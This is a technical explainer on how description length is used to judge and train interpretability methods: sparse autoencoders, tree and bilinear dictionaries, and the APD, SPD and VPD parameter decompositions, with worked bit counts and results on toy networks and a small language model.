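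Bussmann and colleagues did not measure description length or use it to justify their design. With 7-bit strengths, the simple bound from the previous section gives 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits per token for any SAE with this L0 and width. The bound does not reflect the large reduction in absorption, and at a strict tolerance it would favour the BatchTopK SAE, which has lower error.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the animal and bird code. It assigns features to parents and sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. During training, it moves unused children to parents that are often active or that reconstruct poorly. On GPT-2, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and they reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and top-k SAEs. But they also had more features that were never active, which Cao and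 colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

Cao and colleagues did not measure bits either, but the sizes they report allow a rough estimate. One Tree SAE has 6,144 features in its first layer and 18,432 in its second, with 26 and 6 active at a time. Naming the 32 active features takes 467 bits if each is chosen from all 24,576, and 412 if each is chosen from its own layer, because features in the first layer then take fewer bits to name. If every parent had three children, the 26 active parents would leave only 78 candidates for the second layer, and the total would fall to about 365 bits. The real saving would be smaller, because frequently active parents tend to have more children and some features in the second layer have no parent.

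A shorter hierarchical code can still link unrelated concepts. Researchers had often treated two features as parent and child if the child was active only when the parent was, but Cao and colleagues found that many such pairs had no shared meaning. One parent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the parent was also weakly active. Another apparent parent was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning.

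Even this last link would lower the bit count. Suppose the meaningless parent is active on 20% of tokens, and the child is active on 1%, always together with the parent. Reporting the child separately takes H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per token, while reporting it only when the parent is active takes 0.2 × H(0.05) = 0.057. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second test. They trained a classifier to find the direction of the child's concept and required the dictionary directions of both features to align with it. Many more pairs passed in tree SAEs than in other SAEs, although some of the tree SAEs' own links failed.

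Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four SAEs of increasing size together. They linked each feature in the three larger SAEs to a parent in the next smaller one, except for the 20% of features least similar to any possible parent. During training, a penalty pushes each parent's contribution to match the sum of its children's, and the method randomly replaces some parents with their children. In the largest SAE, with 16,384 features, the score for avoiding absorption was 0.922, compared with 0.844 for a standard SAE at nearly the same L0 and error. In the smallest, with 2,048 features, the standard SAE scored slightly higher. Luo and colleagues did not measure bits or appeal to description length. The animal and bird code would not fit their hierarchy exactly, because a child can be active when its parent is not.

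Hierarchical designs have not eliminated absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set requirements for a good hierarchy and tested current SAEs for visual data against them. The features generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption systematically reduced their quality. Absorption occurred both in the familiar form, where the general feature switches off, and in a gradual form.

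### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Splitting and absorption also make it hard to say which features are the basic units of a network. Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which found that when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the features in the larger SAE represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. Chanin and colleagues also mention an example in which a second SAE, trained on the dictionary of the first, divided a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

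Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nested training does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) changes the kind of feature instead of arranging features in a tree. An ordinary SAE feature measures how far an activation extends along one direction. The simplest bilinear feature squares that measurement, so it responds equally to opposite directions. A composite feature adds or subtracts several such squares, so it can respond to a curved region such as an ellipsoid. The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation by summing the features' contributions.

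Dooms and colleagues cite description length as a reason for this design. They want to measure the complexity of the features themselves as well as their activations, and a quadratic formula has a definite set of coefficients to count. They do not report any lengths in bits.

The experiments used the language model Qwen 3.5. Unrestricted quadratic features had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by composite features and then single squares. One would expect this order from the number of coefficients each type can adjust, so the results do not show whether the lower error is worth the longer description.

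Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the overall subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. They conclude that finding the true decomposition may matter less than finding one that is easier to interpret at a competitive error. Description length could help choose between such dictionaries only if their bit counts differ by more than the variation between training runs.

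## How does description length become a training loss for decomposing a network's parameters?

An SAE describes a network's activations but not the weights that produced them. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, uses description length to divide up the weights.

One reason to decompose parameters rather than activations is feature splitting. Suppose a layer of a language model applies the same rotation to every input. A larger dictionary can describe the activations before and after the layer with ever narrower features, and each new feature adds connections to the explanation, even though the rotation has not changed. The components of a weight matrix must add up to that matrix, and Braun and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to keep adding components.

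Activations also reflect patterns in the training data that no later layer uses, and an SAE needs bits to encode these too. A single mechanism may also be spread over several neurons or layers. A vector in the space of all the weights can cover all of it, whereas an SAE usually describes one layer at a time.

Braun and colleagues also hope to explain why related features point in similar directions. For example, an SAE's feature for Einstein resembles its other features for physics, perhaps because later weights apply the same physics-related step to all of them. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, said in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), that this explanation might only postpone the problem, because the components could have an unexplained geometry of their own.

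### A code for the components in use

If θ is the vector of all the network's weights, its C parameter components must satisfy

P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C = θ.

Braun and colleagues call this property faithfulness. It concerns the weights themselves, so it is stricter than matching the network's outputs.

APD determines which components an input needs by giving each component an attribution, a number that estimates how strongly the output depends on that component for that input. The code describes an input by these attributions.

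The derivation starts with components that are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it. If an attribution takes α bits, a dense code that lists all of them takes C × α bits. A sparse code lists only the components with a non-zero attribution and uses log₂ C bits to name each one. For n active components, it takes

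n × (α + log₂ C) bits.

With 1,024 components and α = 8, the dense code takes 8,192 bits. The sparse code takes 18 bits per active component, so it takes 360 bits if 20 are active and is shorter than the dense code with up to 455 active. The sparse code's length has the same form as the bound for SAEs, with components in place of features and attributions in place of strengths.

Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one piece. Sharkey's example is the days of the week, which some networks represent as points on a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, so a step that acts on it may need a rank-two matrix. If the two rank-one pieces are always active together, describing them separately takes two 10-bit indices and two 8-bit attributions, or 36 bits. Treating them as one component takes one index and two attributions, or 26 bits.

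Allowing such groups gives a mixed code, which is sparse between components and dense within them. If R_c is the rank of component c, added up over all the weight matrices it touches, the description length of an input x is

DL(x) = Σ (α × R_c + log₂ C), summed over the active components.

This separates into two terms:

DL(x) = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components).

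Braun and colleagues call the first term minimality and the second simplicity. For example, if three components of ranks 1, 1 and 4 are active, the description takes 3 × 10 + 6 × 8 = 78 bits. Minimality alone would favour a single component containing the whole network, since only one component would ever be active. Simplicity penalises such a component for its very high rank.

### When two parts should merge

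The formula also determines when two rank-one parts should count as one component. When both parts are active, merging them saves one index, which is log₂ C bits. When only one is active, the merged component still sends an attribution for the other, which wastes α bits. Merging therefore shortens the description when

(inputs with both active) × log₂ C > (inputs with only one active) × α.

Equivalently, among the inputs on which at least one part is active, the share on which both are active must exceed

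α / (α + log₂ C).

With 1,024 components, this threshold is 44% (8/18) for α = 8 and 17% (2/12) for α = 2. The table gives total lengths for two parts that are active on 100 inputs between them.

| Inputs with both active | α | Bits if separate | Bits if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 2,520 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 8 | 2,700 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,320 | 1,400 |
| 40 | 2 | 1,680 | 1,400 |

Two parts that overlap on 40 inputs are thus separate mechanisms at 8 bits of precision and a single mechanism at 2 bits. Braun and colleagues accordingly describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. (Since α is a numerical precision, choosing it is part of choosing an encoding language.)

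At α = 0, attributions take no bits and only the indices count. A network with a single component needs no index, because log₂ 1 = 0, so the shortest description leaves the network undivided. As α grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and Braun and colleagues conclude that all components become rank one in the limit. Parts that are always active together are an exception, because merging them saves log₂ C bits at any finite α, although the saving becomes tiny relative to the total.

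Filan raised this case with the example of a car. The speedometer and the steering wheel are both in use whenever the car is moving, so APD might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the function is getting from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it has no consequence. They agreed that APD needs inputs varied enough to include every case in which one mechanism is used without the other.

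The same issue affects networks that multiply group elements, such as the permutation networks. Sharkey thought all their mechanisms might be active on every input. APD would then return the original network, a result Sharkey was willing to accept. The parity circuit would not cause this problem, because its two neurons are never active on the same input and the code therefore keeps them separate at any α above zero.

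### What the code does not count

The code describes which components are active on each input but not what they contain. Although APD shortens this code, the full list of components can be longer than the list of weights. One network that Braun and colleagues used to test APD has two 1,000 × 50 weight matrices, or 100,000 weights in total. A rank-one piece of either matrix takes 1,050 numbers to write down, so a component with one piece in each matrix takes 2,100. The 100 components they hoped to find would take 210,000 numbers, more than twice the number of weights.

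Describing the components adds few bits per input when the dataset is large, as with an SAE's dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the components take 1.68 million bits, or about 1.7 bits per input over a million inputs. An input with one active component takes log₂ 100 + 2 × 8 ≈ 22.6 bits.

The formula penalises rank only because each rank-one piece has its own attribution. It therefore assigns the same number of bits to a piece of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix as to a piece of a 10 × 10 matrix, although the larger piece takes a hundred times as many numbers to specify. Apollo Research, where the team developed APD, describes total rank in a summary of the method as a proxy for the description length of the components. The proxy is rough because it ignores the size of the matrices.

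The same computation may also have a higher total rank when it is spread over two layers than when it fits in one. Braun and colleagues regard this as a flaw because they want the description to depend on the learned algorithm, not the architecture.

The total number of components hardly affects the length either, since doubling it adds one bit per active component. Filan asked why APD minimises the number of components active on each input instead of the total. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, the per-input count is three, even if the second set duplicates the first. Sharkey answered that a small total is also desirable, and that training should push both sets towards the mechanisms the network uses for both inputs. Filan pointed out that this answer assumes the network has a true decomposition. Sharkey had not decided whether it does, or whether people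 just prefer the shortest description as an explanation.

The components must add up to θ, which rules out simply duplicating a mechanism, because two copies would add up to twice the original. But another component could subtract the extra copy.

### The cancelling remainder

Braun and colleagues use such a subtraction to construct a decomposition that satisfies the basic requirements but explains nothing. Take any set of small expert networks that can each do one of the target network's tasks, even if they work quite differently from it. Use their weights as the first C − 1 components, and define the last one as

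P_C = θ − (P₁ + … + P_{C−1}).

The components now add up to the target network, and on every input a single expert gives the right output.

For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input first by 1 and then by 4, so its weights are (1, 4) and its output is 4x. An expert with weights (2, 2) also produces 4x, but its intermediate value is 2x instead of x. The remainder is (1, 4) − (2, 2) = (−1, 2). Removing it changes the network's weights from (1, 4) to (2, 2) but leaves the output at 4x, so the remainder appears to be inactive on every input.

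Removing half of the remainder changes the weights to (1.5, 3) and the output to 4.5x. Braun and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which components are inactive only if ablating them fully or partly, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged. The example fails this test because the remainder appears inactive only when it is entirely present or entirely absent.

The stricter definition assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity: a network's mechanisms add up in parameter space, and one can remove the unused ones independently. This assumption holds approximately in existing theories of how a network could run many small circuits on shared neurons, but whether it holds in trained language models is an empirical question.

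### The losses that APD trains

Nobody could check every combination of partial ablations, and gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of active components or a rank, because neither changes smoothly with the weights. APD therefore trains on substitutes. Its loss has the form

faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity,

where faithfulness is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. The coefficient β absorbs log₂ C. In practice, Braun and colleagues set both α and β by tuning, so the loss is no longer a number of bits, and they report no description lengths for their results.

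For the minimality term, each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and calculate the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Multiply each component by these gradients to estimate how much removing it would change each output. The component's attribution is the root mean square of these estimates.
3. Keep the components with the highest attributions, allowing an average of k per input across the batch.
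4. Run the network again with only those components, and penalise any difference from the original output.

This replaces the count of active components with a fixed budget of k and measures how well the network works within it. Penalising the attributions directly is closer to the original formula, but early versions of that approach worked less well, for reasons that were not identified.

The gradient shows the effect of a small change in the weights, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a component. Sharkey gave the example of an attention head, a part of a language model that selects which earlier tokens to use. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes make almost no difference, so its attribution is low even when removing it would change the output completely.

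APD's simplicity term uses the singular values of each matrix in the active components. These are the strengths of the matrix's perpendicular rank-one pieces, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. The term raises each singular value to a power p of at most 1 and adds up the results, a quantity based on the Schatten norm. For p = 0.9, singular values of 3 and 0.1 give about 2.81, close to the 2.69 for a single value of 3, whereas the rank doubles from 1 to 2. Small amounts of noise therefore add little to the term, but it also falls when a component shrinks without losing rank.

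With these substitutes, APD no longer reliably excludes the cancelling remainder. In the two-weight example, for x = 1, the expert has an attribution of 10 and the remainder 2. With k = 1, APD keeps only the expert, whose output is perfect. At p = 1, the simplicity loss is 2 + 2 = 4 for the expert and 1 + 4 = 5 for the true weights, so APD's loss is lower for the false decomposition.

An extra loss that compares intermediate values can detect this, since the expert produces 2x where the network has x. Braun and colleagues added such a loss in two of their three main experiments because the network might otherwise reach the same outputs by different computations. They do not want to match every intermediate value exactly, since they expect unused components to add some noise to these values, and they consider the right balance an open problem.

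### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first was a model of superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. It compresses its input into a smaller space and then reconstructs it, using the same weight matrix W in both directions. Each column of W handles one input feature, so each expected mechanism is W with all but one column set to zero, which is a rank-one matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not find them all because it yields no more pieces than the rank of W, which is smaller than the number of columns.

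They used one version with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. APD recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 means an identical direction. But the recovered columns were only 89% and 94% of their true length. Braun and colleagues suspect this results from a trade-off between reproducing the output and keeping the simplicity loss low.

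The second network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero on any given input, and should output x + ReLU(x) for each number x. It has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions, so several neurons contribute to each one. APD started with 130 components rather than 100 because some become permanently inactive during training. It found a component for each of the 100 functions.

To test these components, Braun and colleagues removed a random half of them at a time. The output usually changed little if they kept the components responsible for the current input, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. This supports parameter linearity for the network, although they tested only complete removal, not partial ablation. Some components also contributed to a second function, so removing them caused large errors on inputs that used it.

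*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* later cast doubt on whether this network computes all 100 functions. The network's 100 inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional space along fixed random directions that are not exactly perpendicular, so each output picks up a little of the other inputs. The paper found that the network's apparent advantage over one that computes only 50 functions grows with this mixing and vanishes without it. APD still separated the weights by input, but the experiment no longer shows that it can recover 100 nonlinear functions from 50 neurons.

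The third network performs the same task with its 50 neurons divided equally between two layers. Starting with 200 components, APD found some that spanned both layers, which a method treating each layer separately could not do. The results were less clean than with one layer, and more components combined two functions. This network has the same random embedding, so similar doubts may apply to its 100 functions.

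Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand that adds up four wave-like functions, each computed by its own ten neurons and switched on by its own control input. APD assigned most of the weights to the right component but some to the wrong one. They say the example they show is the best of many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different results.

### Sensitivity to the settings

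*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD recovers the true mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings. The hardest setting to choose is k, the average number of components allowed per input. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for a value of k that produced the mechanisms they already knew were there, which would be impossible for a language model. The way the team generated the inputs determined the average number of active features, but k was not always close to that number.

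| Network | Features active per input, on average | k |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 |
| 100 functions, one or two layers | 1 | 1.28 |
| Hand-built, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 |

For the 100 functions, Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than active components. The surplus of active components led APD to spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this problem, but more components then combined two functions. In the two-layer network, forcing every component to have rank one in each layer largely solved both problems. This constraint works when the true mechanisms have that form, but it excludes the higher-rank components that the mixed code could find.

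Filan asked why MDL does not determine the number of components, the way it can choose the degree of a polynomial in a regression. Sharkey replied that one has to fix other quantities, such as the permitted error and the level of simplicity, before asking how few components suffice. Sharkey thinks there may always be a range of best trade-offs instead of a single optimum. The code length formula fixes the exchange rate between components and rank once α is known, but APD tunes that rate separately and never computes the code length.

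Small networks may exaggerate the sensitivity, since features interfere with one another more when there are few dimensions, and Braun and colleagues had fewer difficulties with larger toy networks. However, Bushnaq and colleagues found two deeper networks unmanageably difficult to decompose correctly with APD. One was a deeper version of the two-layer network. The other was the superposition network with an extra identity matrix in the middle, which passes its input on unchanged. The network uses every dimension of this matrix all the time, so the matrix should form one high-rank component.

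Memory is another obstacle. Each component can be as large as the whole network, so 130 components for a network with 100,000 weights can require 13 million numbers. For these reasons, later methods start from rank-one subcomponents and replace gradient attributions with learned estimates of causal importance. They test these estimates by random ablation, and the version that Goodfire applied to a language model also uses adversarial ablation.

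## How is description length used when a whole language model is decomposed?

APD's components are too large for a language model, so two later methods replaced them with smaller pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in 2025 and tested it on toy networks. In 2026, a larger team developed adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a small language model. Both methods train on penalties that stand in for parts of a description length, rather than calculating the length itself. The VPD team counts bits only after training, when it groups the pieces.

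### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and stores each one as two vectors. A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. The language model decomposed with VPD has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors). The 38,912 subcomponents for these weights take about 121 million numbers, whereas the same number of APD components would take 1.1 trillion.

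In place of APD's gradient attributions, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which says how far it resists removal. To test this value, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present, and one with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength. SPD runs the network with all the masks in place and penalises any difference from the original output.

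Nobody can measure g directly for every subcomponent and input, so a separate network learns to predict it. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny predictor. VPD uses a single transformer that reads activations from all layers and positions. By its reported dimensions, that transformer has about 400 million weights in its layers alone, 14 times as many as in the matrices it helps to decompose. The description length doesn't include the predictor's size, because a reader who receives a list of the important subcomponents doesn't need the predictor. But someone who wants to predict which subcomponents will matter on a new input would need it, or a simpler rule that makes the same predictions.

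The predictor could satisfy the output test by setting every g to 1. The importance-minimality loss prevents this by penalizing the sum of |g|^p over all subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues lower p from 2 to 0.4 during VPD training, which makes the sum more like a count. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 at p = 2 and 0.40 at p = 0.4. Each important subcomponent then adds about the same amount to the sum, much as each index takes the same number of bits in a fixed-length code.

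This penalty discourages needless splitting. If a necessary subcomponent is split into two halves, both are necessary, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2. Penalizing the squared strengths of an SAE's features would instead encourage splitting, because replacing one feature of strength 1 with two of strength ½ lowers that penalty from 1 to ½.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks that APD had been tested on, and in the two deeper ones where APD had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to GPT-2 and to a toy transformer trained to copy repeated sequences. In the toy transformer, SPD found the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2, ablating one or two subcomponents made the model less likely to complete a sentence about Tiger Woods with "golf" and had little effect on its recall of unrelated facts. The evaluation was qualitative and covered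 only a few tasks.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Random masks rule out the cancelling remainder that APD could accept. In the two-weight example, the network has weights (1, 4), the false expert has (2, 2), and the remainder is (−1, 2). The remainder's two numbers belong to different matrices, so SPD masks them separately. The output then ranges from 2x to 8x depending on the masks, instead of staying at 4x, which raises the reconstruction loss.

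The masks also discourage a subtler form of feature splitting, in which several narrow copies, each for a different context, replace a general mechanism. Only one copy is important at a time, so the importance penalty does not increase. But suppose the mechanism multiplies its input by 4 and there are three copies. If the masks leave the two unneeded copies half present, the output is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 times the input instead of 4.

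However, random masks test only the average case. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random masks could give worse-than-random outputs under masks chosen to do damage. VPD therefore adds an adversarial loss. An optimiser adjusts the masks step by step, within the limits set by the importances, to make the output as wrong as possible, and VPD trains the subcomponents to keep the output accurate under those masks. VPD also puts the part of each matrix that the subcomponents fail to reproduce into a remainder and fixes its importance at zero, so the network has to keep working when the optimiser removes any part of it.

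Complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because an optimiser can exploit noise. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each add +0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. If the signs are random, the noise typically adds up to around 0.3. An optimiser that removes all the negative contributions can push the total to about 5, even though the network makes no real use of any of these subcomponents. To limit this, the evaluation applies the same masks to every text in a batch. Masks tuned to the noise on one text then do little harm on the others, while masks that exploit a systematic flaw still do damage on many texts.

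### Why frequent use adds to the loss

A rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated mechanisms. If one reads direction v₁, the other reads v₂, and both write to u, their sum is the single rank-one matrix u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. The importance penalty does not favor separating them, because at least one is important whenever the combined matrix is. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD runs, where a subcomponent took part in one computation when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated one when its input was strongly negative.

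They added a frequency-minimality loss to break up such pairs. If importances are either 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important at n positions in a batch adds

n × log₂(1 + n)

to this loss, before averaging over the batch. For n = 1,000, this is about 9,967. Two subcomponents that are important at 500 positions each add about 8,969 between them, so splitting saves roughly 1,000, or one unit per use. In general, halving the frequency of each piece saves about n.

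The importance penalty favors keeping the two mechanisms in one subcomponent if they sometimes occur together, because separate subcomponents would then both count. VPD gives the frequency term half the weight of the importance term, so a subcomponent with 1,000 uses is worth splitting into two equally frequent ones only if they occur together on fewer than about 8% of those uses.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error, but they also offer an argument from information theory. It concerns the precision with which one has to write down a subcomponent's numbers:

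1. Storing each number with b bits introduces a rounding error δ proportional to 2^−b.
2. Wherever the subcomponent is important, this error changes the network's output by an amount roughly proportional to δ^k, for some whole number k.
3. Over n uses, the total change is proportional to n × δ^k, and it has to stay below a fixed tolerance.
4. The number of bits must therefore be at least (1/k) × log₂ n plus a constant.

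If the change in output grows with the square of the rounding error (k = 2), a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. When the description of each position includes the subcomponents that matter there, n uses add a term that grows as n log₂ n.

This appears to conflict with Shannon's code, which gives frequent items shorter codewords. Suppose a batch has 64,000 uses and one subcomponent accounts for 1,000 of them. Its Shannon index takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, or 6,000 bits over all its uses. If the subcomponent is split into two halves with 500 uses each, each half needs a 7-bit index, for a total of 7,000 bits. Splitting therefore adds 1,000 bits to the indices, the same number it removes from VPD's loss.

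Shannon's calculation concerns the name of a subcomponent (its index), while VPD's concerns its contents. If a description writes out the contents at every use, they make up most of its length. A subcomponent of a 768 × 768 attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, so storing each with half a bit less saves 768 bits per use, while the name needs only one extra bit. But if the sender transmits the contents once and afterwards sends only indices, as with an SAE's dictionary, splitting nearly doubles the contents and also lengthens the indices. The frequency penalty therefore makes sense as a description length only for a reader who sees each position in isolation.

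VPD found a subcomponent in a key matrix of the second attention layer that is important on 99.8% of tokens and helps the layer attend to recent tokens. An efficient code uses an average of only 0.02 bits per token to record whether this subcomponent is important. But the frequency loss penalises it more heavily than most others, at about 15 units per use for a batch of 32,768 tokens.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

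A mechanism may need several subcomponents, possibly from different matrices. To assemble these, Bushnaq and colleagues count bits in much the same way as APD's original formula. For k groups, they minimise

Σ s × (log₂ k + α × r), summed over the groups,

where s is the number of positions at which a group is important and r is its total rank. A group counts as important if any of its members has an importance above 0.01.

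The paper considers two kinds of reader. One reads descriptions for a whole dataset and receives the list of groups once, so each important group then takes only an index of log₂ k bits. The other wants to understand a single position and has to receive the matrices themselves, whose description length is proportional to their rank. In APD, α was the number of bits for an attribution, but here it sets how much the single-position reader matters relative to the whole-dataset reader.

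As in APD, α determines how readily groups merge. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two rank-one subcomponents are important equally often. They merge if they coincide on more than 13% of their uses when α = 1, or more than 60% when α = 10. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analyses, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair at a time, choosing at random among the pairs that shorten the description most. It continues until a single group remains, and the researchers then go back to the point where merging stopped saving bits. Because the calculation compares importances only at the same position in the text, it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions, such as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token.

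In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal report shared by Goodfire, Mayner tested whether joint importance is the right basis for grouping. On 20 decompositions of toy networks, groups based on joint importance matched the known mechanisms with a score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best gradient-based alternative scored 0.25. Treating importances above 0.1 as 1 and the rest as 0 gave 0.98, while VPD's default cutoff of 0.01 gave 0.76. In the language model, groups based on joint importance also preserved the model's predictions better than two gradient-based alternatives.

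These scores depend on already knowing the correct number of groups, so they do not show that the MDL formula would find that number. Joint importance scored no better than chance on 27 artificial decompositions in which Mayner had planted the groups, while one of the gradient-based methods reached 0.36.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, including the embeddings, and was trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. (An MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately.) At the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still alive, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. An average of 205 had an importance above zero at each position, about 2% of those alive.

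These figures give a rough description length. Naming 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents takes about 2,720 bits as an ordered list, or about 1,440 if the order doesn't matter. Describing their contents takes far more, because each subcomponent has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers. Together the 205 have between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, which is only 1–3% of the weights that VPD decomposed but still a lot to read for a single word of text.

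The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without the remainder. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first predicted text this well.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
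| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 comes from using every subcomponent, which makes for a long description. Using only the 205 important ones gives a loss of 2.94. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, that is about a third of a bit per token worse than the original model, which had reached that loss after only 12% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features. They caution that such percentages are comparable only if both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

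The decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they diverge. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the masks, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the two longest searches made the predictions much worse than uninformed guessing.

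These searches removed or weakened only subcomponents already classed as at least partly unimportant. The figure of 205 therefore depends on how hard one looks for damaging combinations. A stricter test would probably class more subcomponents as important and lengthen the description. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD can become substantially more robust, but they have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people might realistically perform when studying or editing a model.

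### Does VPD split features?

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. By a stricter definition of "alive" (active at least once per million tokens), all four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. When the transcoders' dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of live features grew almost in proportion.

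They also checked how often one direction in a smaller dictionary had several close matches in a larger one, which would suggest that it had split. This happened for 57% of transcoder features and 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. The VPD figure is weak evidence against splitting, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions, and even VPD runs that differed only in their random seed had an average best similarity of 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore have no match in another run, whether or not any have split. The stable number of live subcomponents is more convincing evidence.

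The low similarity between seeds also means that the training losses do not determine a single set of subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, with a similarity of 0.81 for those that cover one layer each. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored slightly lower than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally good decompositions.

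### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction loss increased. Counting active elements fairly is difficult because the elements differ in size. In this model, a feature of a per-layer transcoder has 1,536 numbers, while a VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, and each MLP has two matrices. They therefore measured sparsity in three ways:

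- active features or subcomponents per module, which is a weight matrix for VPD and an encoder for a transcoder
- active elements that contribute to reconstructing one MLP's output
- total parameters in the active elements

VPD had a smaller increase in loss at a given sparsity on all three measures of sparsity. None of them counts bits, although the number of active parameters comes close to the length of the contents for someone who reads one position at a time.

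This comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, the best ones increased the loss less than VPD did. For example, a per-layer transcoder with 16 active features per layer increased it by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

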